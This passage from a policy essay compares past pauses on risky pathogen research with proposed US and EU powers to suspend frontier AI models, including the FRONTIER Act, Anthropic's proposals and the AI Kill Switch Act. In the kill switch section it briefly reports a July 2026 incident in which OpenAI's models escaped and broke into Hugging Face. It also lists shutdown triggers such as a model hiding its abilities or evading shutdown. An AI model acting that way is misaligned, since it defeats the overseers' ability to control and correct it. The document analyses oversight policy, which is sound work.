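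In 2007 the board proposed a narrower class. Research is "of concern" only if people can reasonably anticipate, from what they know now, that others could directly misapply its results to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or equipment. "Reasonably" leaves out far-fetched routes to harm. "Directly" leaves out findings that would need years of further work before they hurt anyone. The board also listed seven kinds of result that should make a reviewer look more closely:

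- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- creating a new pathogen or bringing back an extinct one.

Plenty of ordinary laboratory work fits this list. For instance, studying why a drug has stopped working requires microbes that resist it. So when the government adopted the idea in 2012, it added a second list, of 15 pathogens and toxins, and required review only for research that involved one of them. Later rules changed both lists and, in 2026, what happened to research that met the definition.

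| Rules | Agents covered | Results that count | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Seven | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Greater transmissibility or virulence | Review by the health department before funding |
| 2024 | A longer list, plus pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Nine for the listed agents | Review, stricter for possible pandemic pathogens |
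| 2026 | Any pathogen or biological toxin | Seven | No federal funding |

The 2012 list was too narrow in at least one respect, since it included no coronavirus even though SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2003. A fixed list of pathogens also goes out of date, as the chemical schedules that omitted Novichok did. The 2024 rules were broader, though less broad than the government had first proposed, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter control, gave the rules an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new policy was much clearer than the old guidance.

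Lipsitch was less happy with the next version, the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, which drops the list of agents and relies on a judgment about consequences. A result counts only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that fills hospitals until they cannot function properly. The policy gives no number of deaths. For borderline research, the test is whether experts would expect the result with a "non-trivial likelihood", the same vague term that xAI used in its safety framework. Lipsitch told *Science*, in an article that Huxiu carried in translation, that officials could end up applying the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results.

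The seven results in the 2026 policy are close to the board's 2007 list. The board used its list to pick out research that deserved a closer look. The government now uses the results to decide what it will not fund at all, so catching harmless projects does much more damage. A footnote softens the prohibition somewhat by requiring reviewers to weigh the value of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments. But a scientist who wants to know in advance whether a project is legal to fund has to guess how reviewers will weigh that value.

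### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. In July 1974 eleven leading scientists, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would give them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours.

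Nobody had fallen ill from such work. The signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the delay to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the new molecules from spreading.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to let most of the work resume, but experiments that looked riskier would need more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

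Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although nobody had the power to enforce it. But in 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene broke the NIH guidelines by using a carrier molecule before NIH had certified it. The researchers destroyed what they had made and started again with an approved carrier.

The rules also slowed research. A Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene needed a maximum-security laboratory, so in 1978 it had to use one at Porton Down, a British military site. The attempt failed. That summer Genentech, a young company that did not have to follow the guidelines, got bacteria to make human insulin. It had built the insulin genes chemically, a method the guidelines treated more leniently anyway.

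Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments in July 1976 while a panel of residents studied them. The following February, the city made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone there, including private laboratories, which the guidelines had not previously bound.

The feared hazards never appeared. In the late 1970s NIH scientists tested one of the worrying combinations on mice, under maximum containment, and found it far less infectious than the virus it came from. NIH loosened the guidelines in stages and by the early 1980s had exempted most experiments. The guidelines are still in force, but in August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk research. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), the new policy would still bind only institutions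 that NIH supports.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The next big dispute began in 2011, when two research groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from one person to another. Flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days from January 2012. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they did not resume until January 2013, a month before the US government issued new rules.

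In October 2014 the White House announced its own pause. That summer, government laboratories had mishandled live anthrax, sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved the experiments that officials then paused, but they showed that well-run laboratories make serious mistakes, as the critics had argued. The critics also argued that a mistake with a more transmissible virus could start a pandemic.

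The pause stopped new federal funding for research that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air among mammals. Officials asked researchers who already had grants to stop such work voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on these experiments. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two ferret studies, told Greenfieldboyce (2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about those under way.

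Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were trying to develop laboratory animals for testing vaccines, so the original wording had covered work that few people wanted to stop.

The pause was also meant to produce better evidence, but it largely failed to. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of this kind of flu research in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led the other ferret study, calculated that his laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years, a rate at least three million times lower.

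Almost any threshold would fall between Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and Fouchier's. If the British benchmark for chemical sites is extended with a = 1, an accident that kills a million people is tolerable at most once in 100 million years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit, and Fouchier's is about 330 times lower than the limit. The government paid for a risk assessment of about a thousand pages, but its analysts mostly compared one kind of experiment with another because they had too little data on laboratory accidents to determine the absolute risk.

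NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years and two months, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing such projects before funding them. By 2022, only three projects had gone through that review. Either very little research was dangerous enough to need it, or funders were interpreting the definition of such research narrowly.

A case from the pause supports the less comfortable explanation. In 2016 an NIH committee considered a plan to alter bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology with American money. NIH decided that the pause did not cover the work because the altered viruses could not reasonably be expected to be more dangerous to people. Emails that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know published in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* suggest that the reviewers had doubts but relied on assumptions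 and did not investigate further. The group has long criticized this research, and the emails do not show that the project caused any harm, but they do show that the decision depended heavily on how a few officials interpreted "reasonably".

### The pause ordered in May 2025

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". He defined this research by the seven familiar results and their possible consequences for society. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2024 rules were due to take effect the next day, and universities had already prepared for them.

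The evidence was partly historical. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) says that laboratory accidents "likely caused" Covid-19 and the 1977 Russian flu. The 1977 virus closely matched strains from about 1950, so many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, and many virologists think the virus more likely came from animals. The argument for caution holds either way, because a laboratory accident could cause a future pandemic even if one did not cause Covid-19.

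The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), required agencies to end funding for such work in China and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also required them to suspend funding for the rest at least until the government completed a new policy, due within 120 days. The order allowed exceptions, but NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would not accept requests for them. NIH also gave grant holders 12 days to search their own projects for work it had missed.

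By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It said that most of these studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs and the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. The group also cited a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe.

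Tuberculosis is a strange target for a rule against sudden epidemics, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it. It also kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on it means more people die. ASM, the microbiologists' society, and other groups protested that the suspended work had already passed a high level of review. NTI, a security organisation, liked other parts of the order but warned in *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise* that the White House had not defined the paused work well.

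Opponents of gain-of-function research, by contrast, thought the pause did too little. Reason (2025) reported in September that the 120-day deadline had passed without a policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH, called the delay very disappointing. When the people applying a pause disagree about what it covers, it can evidently restrict too much tuberculosis research and too little virus research.

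The policy came out on July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order. The order had suspended the research at least until the policy was complete, and the policy continued the suspension until agencies had also issued detailed guidance and set up a single independent review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed on July 28 that the flagged projects were still on hold. The review body was due in October, the guidance for research institutions in November, and departments' wider guidance in January. In September, Huxiu reported that 40 projects remained suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that NIH had also stopped some antibody studies that did not use the pathogens directly.

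Some of these projects may never restart. Once the pause ends, the review body will recommend whether borderline cases fall under the definition, normally within 90 days. For research that does, the pause will be followed by a permanent ban on federal funding.

NIH can enforce a suspension on its own grants by withholding money, but it has a harder time finding work that researchers fail to declare. The new policy requires anyone whose project unexpectedly meets the definition to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society fears such penalties will drive scientists away from valuable research that only comes close to meeting the definition.

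### When a pause works

One reading of this record is that pauses work when the field is small, the activity is easy to identify and one funder pays for most of it. The 1974 moratorium fits well because few laboratories could do the experiments, the letter named them precisely, and most of the people who mattered could meet in one conference centre. In 2014 NIH could find the affected projects and write to each researcher. Central funding makes a pause easy to impose, but it doesn't ensure that the pause covers the right experiments. In 2025 NIH was still the central funder, but the activity had grown from work on three kinds of virus to anything that might make any pathogen worse, and even NIH's own staff could not agree on what belonged on the list.

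The three pauses also differed in who wanted them to end. Berg and his colleagues had stopped their own research, so they had a strong reason to organise a meeting and agree on precautions, which they did within seven months. The officials writing the 2026 policy had no experiments of their own on hold. That probably explains part of the delay, although their policy was also harder to draft. A firm deadline does not necessarily prevent such delays, because the order set one and the suspension continued after it passed.

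The less favourable reading is that the pauses delayed useful work and did not cover private and foreign laboratories. The insulin, MERS and tuberculosis projects support the first criticism, though the delays were very unequal. The seven-month Asilomar pause held up a technology that later transformed medicine, but lasting damage from the delay is hard to find. A tuberculosis team that loses its grant for over a year may also lose its staff.

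Under Sunstein's argument for keeping options open, a delay should be judged by what people could learn from it. The 1974 moratorium was reasonable by that standard, because it led to containment rules under which scientists could test the hazard. The experiments turned out to be safe, but nobody knew that in 1974. The 2014 pause lasted longer, and the main estimates still differed by a factor of millions when it ended. A pause can even prevent the research that would show whether it is needed, unless someone allows a few of the forbidden experiments under strict containment, as NIH did with its mice.

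The complaint about private work is correct, but the 2026 policy partly addresses it. In 2022 Boston University scientists altered a coronavirus without clearing the experiment with NIH, and the university argued that it didn't have to, partly because it had paid for the work itself. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that take federal life-science money must report their privately funded work too. For laboratories that take none, equivalent precautions are only "strongly encouraged". Trump's order had called for a strategy on such research by November 2025, along with a proposal for any legislation it needed, but the policy came out eight months after that date and still left the matter to a working group.

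The 1974 letter had more influence abroad than either government pause, because it appealed to scientists directly and because foreign researchers had helped shape what followed. Cutting off American grants keeps American money out of a dangerous experiment in another country, but if the laboratory finds another sponsor, it is no longer bound by the conditions of the American grant.

The 2026 policy bans funding for mirror bacteria, which may suit this kind of control better than anything else the policy covers. Few laboratories could try to make them, and specialists would recognise an attempt long before it succeeded.

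## Powers to halt an AI model: who decides, on what evidence, for how long

The US government could pause biological research because it funded most of the work. The leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so officials need another power to make one of them stop. In June 2026, US officials used export-control law for this purpose. Members of Congress have since proposed powers designed specifically to stop AI companies, and the European Commission already has such a power.

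The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23. They had shortened it from a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

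### What counts as imminent

The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, limit to a single incident and exemption for public information. SB 53 covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the bill adds help with cyber weapons. A model could therefore meet the definition by helping a person write destructive software, as well as by carrying out an attack itself.

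An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this definition, a risk can be present while the harm is still far off. Suppose a new model could guide someone through three years of work to build a biological weapon. The risk exists from the day of release, so it is arguably "present". On that reading, every catastrophic risk that has already arisen is imminent, and the word "imminent" adds nothing. If a court instead required the attack itself to be near, the Secretary could not act until the attacker was almost ready. Suspending the model at that point would do little good, because the attacker would already have the instructions.

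A better test might be whether a slower procedure would come too late to prevent the harm. Officials could then act against the model in this example on the day of its release, but not against one whose faults the company could fix in time under threat of a fine.

The emergency power also depends on training compute, because the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Secretary could not suspend a model below that threshold, however dangerous it turned out to be. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it. The bill allows the Commerce Department to raise the threshold but not to lower it. But the emergency power has no revenue test, so it would cover a start-up that had trained a model above the threshold.

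### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The bill uses a second measure of danger in routine inspections. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether the company's precautions are sufficient for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

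This supplies something that SB 53 lacks, since nobody can apply the test without some idea of how likely a catastrophe is. But the answer depends heavily on assumptions that the bill leaves open. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths. If the evaluator values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is:

0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

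The model passes, but at $20 million a life, the value the bill's thresholds seem to imply, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model narrowly fails.

Either way, the test is very lenient by the standards of industrial safety. The model in this example would cause a million deaths 100,000 times as often as the British benchmark for chemical sites allows when extended with a = 1. A developer whose model had passed would also not need to keep reducing the risk, as a British chemical company would, even if a $1 million safeguard would halve it.

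There is a reasonable case for weighing a model's benefits when deciding whether to halt it. A model that speeds up vaccine development may save more people than it endangers, and a rule that ignored this could lead to deaths. But the people who benefit may not be the people who bear the risk, and comparing totals does not show this.

### From a warning to an order

If an evaluator determines that a model fails the benefits test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. The 72 hours start at that determination, which may come weeks after the first worrying result.

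Evaluators would have mixed incentives. The company hires them, which may make them reluctant to report problems. But the Commerce Department must revoke an evaluator's licence if a model the evaluator verified turns out to fall short, unless the evaluator had found the problem and the company failed to fix it. Losing the licence would be their main risk, because the bill protects evaluators from lawsuits after a catastrophe except in cases of willful misconduct.

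Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should do the evaluations itself at first, because there is no independent market for them yet. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this problem by letting the Secretary act without a referral. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control or the theft of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened.

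An order would then go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
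3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary may replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This requires a written finding that gives the facts and the reasons.
5. The Secretary may renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time, based on the facts at that point.

The bill does not limit the number of renewals. If the provisional order ran its full 45 days, keeping a model suspended for a year would take three renewals.

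At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened, which is a lower standard than showing that it probably did. A low standard makes sense for a short emergency order, since officials may have only a few days of evidence.

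The company might reasonably object that the Secretary decides the outcome of the hearing and may appoint the officer who conducts it. Except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order until a final one has replaced it. A company could therefore lose 45 days of business to a mistaken order that lapsed without review by a judge.

The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the judge checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, but does not decide afresh how dangerous the model is. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. Violating it can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

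### How a halt would end

The 2025 suspension of biological research continued past its deadline because nothing ended it automatically. By contrast, a halt under the FRONTIER Act would end unless the Secretary acted to continue it. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it, along with any repairs that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order once the company meets those criteria or the imminent risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days to a company's request to lift it.

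This protects companies well, but it could also end the halt on a dangerous model by accident. Suppose the Secretary misses the deadline for renewing a final order by a day. A new final order requires a provisional order already in force, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. If the model is as dangerous as before, the Secretary can't use the emergency power to halt it again. A short grace period for late renewals would fix this.

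The Secretary can limit a suspension to some users or purposes, or allow the model's use only with certain safeguards. A company could then keep testing a suspended model to show that it had fixed the problem. Without such an exception, the halt might prevent the research needed to lift it, as happened with some of the pauses in biology.

### Copies and descendants

A developer could try to escape an order by changing the model slightly and renaming it. The bill therefore extends an order to any version made by altering the original's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers any model developed later and trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's weights, outputs or internal representations. This would include distillation, which New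 York's legislators dropped from their bill.

The rule could also apply to many models that were not built to evade an order. Developers often use one model's output to train the next, so an order against one model could delay its successor, even if the successor lacked the dangerous ability. The Secretary could write an exception into the order, but would have to foresee the need for it.

The rule is much weaker against models that anyone can download. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. Someone who has already downloaded the model and has no dealings with the developer isn't bound, even though their copy fits the bill's description of a modified model. The emergency power is therefore useful mainly before such models are released.

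### Support, objections and the bill's prospects

In *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. Some critics of the June discussion draft came to support the new version. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted improvements.

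One dispute is over the bill's ban on states imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. Supporters want to spare companies from differing state rules. But if Congress sets a weak standard, or the Commerce Department never uses its powers, the states could no longer make up for it in those areas.

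In November, three other members of the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline of a different arrangement, the SAFE AI Act, which would let states adopt stronger protections than the federal ones. It too would include emergency authority to stop models that pose what Jacobs called "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording.

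The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September committee session to amend the bill and wanted to add rules on containing models during testing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends on January 3, 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

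### Putting the evidence to a judge

Companies tend to be wary of a power held by one cabinet member. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), Anthropic accepted that there should be a way to block models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and offered legislators options for limiting that power.

In the version it described most fully, a government agency would review the reports that developers and independent evaluators publish. The agency could act if a required report was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the company, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the company or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The remedies would range from fines to a ban on deploying further models until the company corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already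 in use.

Legislators could guard against overreach by requiring the agency to sue and letting a court decide the remedy. Temporary measures could be allowed in an emergency, but they would expire after a set period unless the court upheld them. Legislators could also allow the agency to act only on the failures listed above, not on its own assessment of risk.

Forbidding the agency to rely on its own judgment would protect companies from officials who dislike them or know little about AI. But it could also leave the agency powerless when an evaluator makes a mistake. Suppose a qualified evaluator with full access wrongly clears a model, and government scientists then find that it can design a dangerous virus. Because the assessment met the formal requirements, the agency could do nothing until someone revised it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that government should always keep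 its own authority, even after approving private evaluators. Anthropic did propose ways to keep companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, such as rating evaluators and assigning good ones at random.

The remedies also start later than those in the FRONTIER Act, because they cover deployment and do not include stopping a training run. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with three days in the House bill.

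Under a draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published on October 16, the government could block a model only by showing a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

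Federal judges can act quickly, and in an emergency they often grant a temporary restraining order within a day. Evidence is the bigger difficulty, because the company holds most of what a judge would need to see. The government would need early access to test results and incident reports to make its case, so a court-based system depends more on good inspection than the Secretary's emergency power does. The advantage of going to court is that someone with no part in the dispute would examine the evidence before a long halt. The two approaches can be combined, with an official acting first and a judge deciding within days whether the order should continue.

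### The European power

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can fine providers that refuse.

The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer safeguards that the Commission then makes binding. It can also run its own tests on the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The Commission can require specific safeguards only if its evaluation has found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The article does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal, though this is the more drastic measure. European law requires all such measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect evidence at least as strong for a withdrawal.

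The Commission's power to withdraw a model is not tied to a fixed number of deaths and does not require an emergency. It also has no time limit, so a company whose model had been withdrawn would have to persuade the Commission to change its mind or challenge the decision in court. But the power covers only the European market, so the developer can go on training the model and using it in California.

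| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Duration | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination; "adequate evidence" if the company requests a hearing | Up to 45 days | Company meets the stated criteria, risk passes or order lapses |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, with court review | Written finding that a court does not consider arbitrary | 90 days, renewable | As above |
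| Anthropic's options (June 2026) | Missing or inadequate reports, or a finding of significant risk | An agency, or a court at its request | Evidence of a listed failure, if legislators limit the agency's discretion | Emergency measures expire unless a court upholds them | Company corrects the failure |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission, with court review | No separate standard for withdrawal | No fixed limit | Commission lifts the measure or a court annuls it |

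### A kill switch

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require a forecast of catastrophe. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, relies more on what a model has already done. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to slow down or shut off a model.

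The possible triggers in the House kill switch bill include conduct that leads to at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are much higher, at 50 people and $1 billion, but they count foreseeable harm, whereas these count harm that has already happened. If a model gave someone a workable plan for a biological weapon, the FRONTIER Act could apply before anyone was hurt, while the kill switch bill's casualty test would not be met until at least ten people had died.

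The bill's other triggers apply earlier. They include a loss of control and a model's attempts to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown. Investigators can establish such events from records, without estimating how many people might die. An escape like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face, could qualify even though nobody died. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would also have to connect the escape to a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage.

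The bill would require companies to build the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, so that an order to stop a model can be carried out. It covers companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally models that cost at least $100 million in computing to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

Shutting down a widely used model could itself do harm, for example if hospitals or power companies relied on it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* recognises the risk to critical infrastructure and lists milder measures, such as moving an operation to a backup or to an earlier version of the model. Going back to an earlier version seems sensible if the danger comes from a new ability, but not if every version shares the fault.

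Lieu argued that powerful systems can go rogue or resist human intervention, so the government needs clear authority to shut them down. Moran presented the bill as good stewardship that leaves AI free to advance. Foreign customers may see it differently, because the US government could cut off a service they depend on. The same week, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, after the government abruptly restricted some new models.

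### What companies and officials have halted

Anthropic acted first, in April 2026, when it restricted who could use Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. The company set the criterion and judged the evidence itself. It kept developing successors, though, and a newer version, Mythos 5, was in use by June.

On June 12 the government then used an export-control directive to have Anthropic suspend some access to Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, as PYMNTS reports in *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Politico attributed this, and a similar clampdown on OpenAI, to possible security risks. The halt was short, and by July 23 Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described it as having "temporarily blocked" access.

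Export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose. They govern what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, so they suit cases where the worry is that a rival state will obtain a model. If the worry is that anyone could use the model to attack a power grid, an American customer may be just as dangerous as a foreign one. Lieu and Moran cited the June directive in support of their bill.

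Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to give the company a written basis for the order and criteria for lifting it, and to notify Congress within three days. To stop officials from avoiding these safeguards, the bill would also forbid any federal official, including the president, to halt a model by any other route because of imminent catastrophic risk. However, this ban applies only when that risk is a substantial part of the official's reason. An official who described the danger as serious but not imminent, or as a matter of foreign competition, could still try to use export controls, so the bill could make it easier to restrict a model by claiming that it was less dangerous.

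In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, and OpenAI paused training. Voluntary halts like these can begin without a new law or a hearing. But each company judges whether it has kept its own promise and decides when to resume, and a company that stops alone may lose customers to rivals. A shared limit would reduce that pressure, but the companies would have to agree on what to measure, and in November they disagreed about perplexity. Both released new models that month, which doesn't show whether training had slowed, because they could have finished training those models earlier.

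President Trump also took a voluntary approach. In mid-September he still opposed regulating AI, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On September 29 he and the leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

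These deadlines could make a later halt better informed, since auditors may find dangers that officials would otherwise miss. But the deadlines don't halt any model themselves, and an auditor who found a danger would need someone with the legal power to act on it. Until Congress passes a law, federal officials may have to fall back on export controls again.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sought a much broader halt on November 12, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), in Claims Journal, reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

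The companies have to stop only if a judge orders them to. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property, which is hard when the harm they fear hasn't happened yet. The state's supreme court made this somewhat easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted that staff time spent countering a harmful practice can count as a loss. The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that the risk is realistic, but they don't establish that selling AI is unfair under the statute.

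If the plaintiffs won, the judge would have to decide which models are too advanced, what would make them safe enough to resume, and who should check. Congress and the Commission have specialists to help with this, while a judge would depend largely on experts hired by the two sides. The FRONTIER Act might not prevent such lawsuits, because it preserves state laws that apply to businesses in general. A permanent injunction could also last far longer than the bill's 90-day orders, and no one would have to make a new finding to keep it in place.

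## How AI fares under these tests: ordinary tools, frontier models and superintelligence

The emergency orders and pledges of 2026 mostly concern the most capable AI models. But "AI" also covers spam filters, and some campaigners use the word for machines that nobody has built yet. *Narrow AI products* do one kind of job, such as reading X-rays or scoring loan applications. *Frontier models* are the most capable general models of their time. *Superintelligence* would exceed human cognitive ability across most tasks. Regulators have little reason to treat these three alike, and the four tests give different results for each.

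| Test | Narrow products | Frontier models | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually one person or a few at a time | Possibly mass casualties, through a weapon or a cyberattack | Possibly everyone |
| Controllability | Mostly good, because the owner can withdraw the product | Mixed, and poor once anyone can download the model | Unknown |
| Uplift | Usually small | Large in hacking, uncertain in biology | Unknown, probably very large |
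| Cost of restriction | High for a general ban, low for product standards | High for a ban, much lower for testing and security rules | No present users, but possibly enormous future benefits |

### Narrow products

Suppose a hospital uses software to look for tumours in X-rays, and the software misses some that a radiologist would have caught. Patients may die, and nobody can reverse that. But the hospital can compare the software's readings with later diagnoses, find the fault and go back to radiologists the same day. The software gives an attacker nothing useful. Banning it would mean missing any tumours that it finds but people overlook. Andrew Ng's advice to regulate applications fits this case well, and medical-device regulators already work that way.

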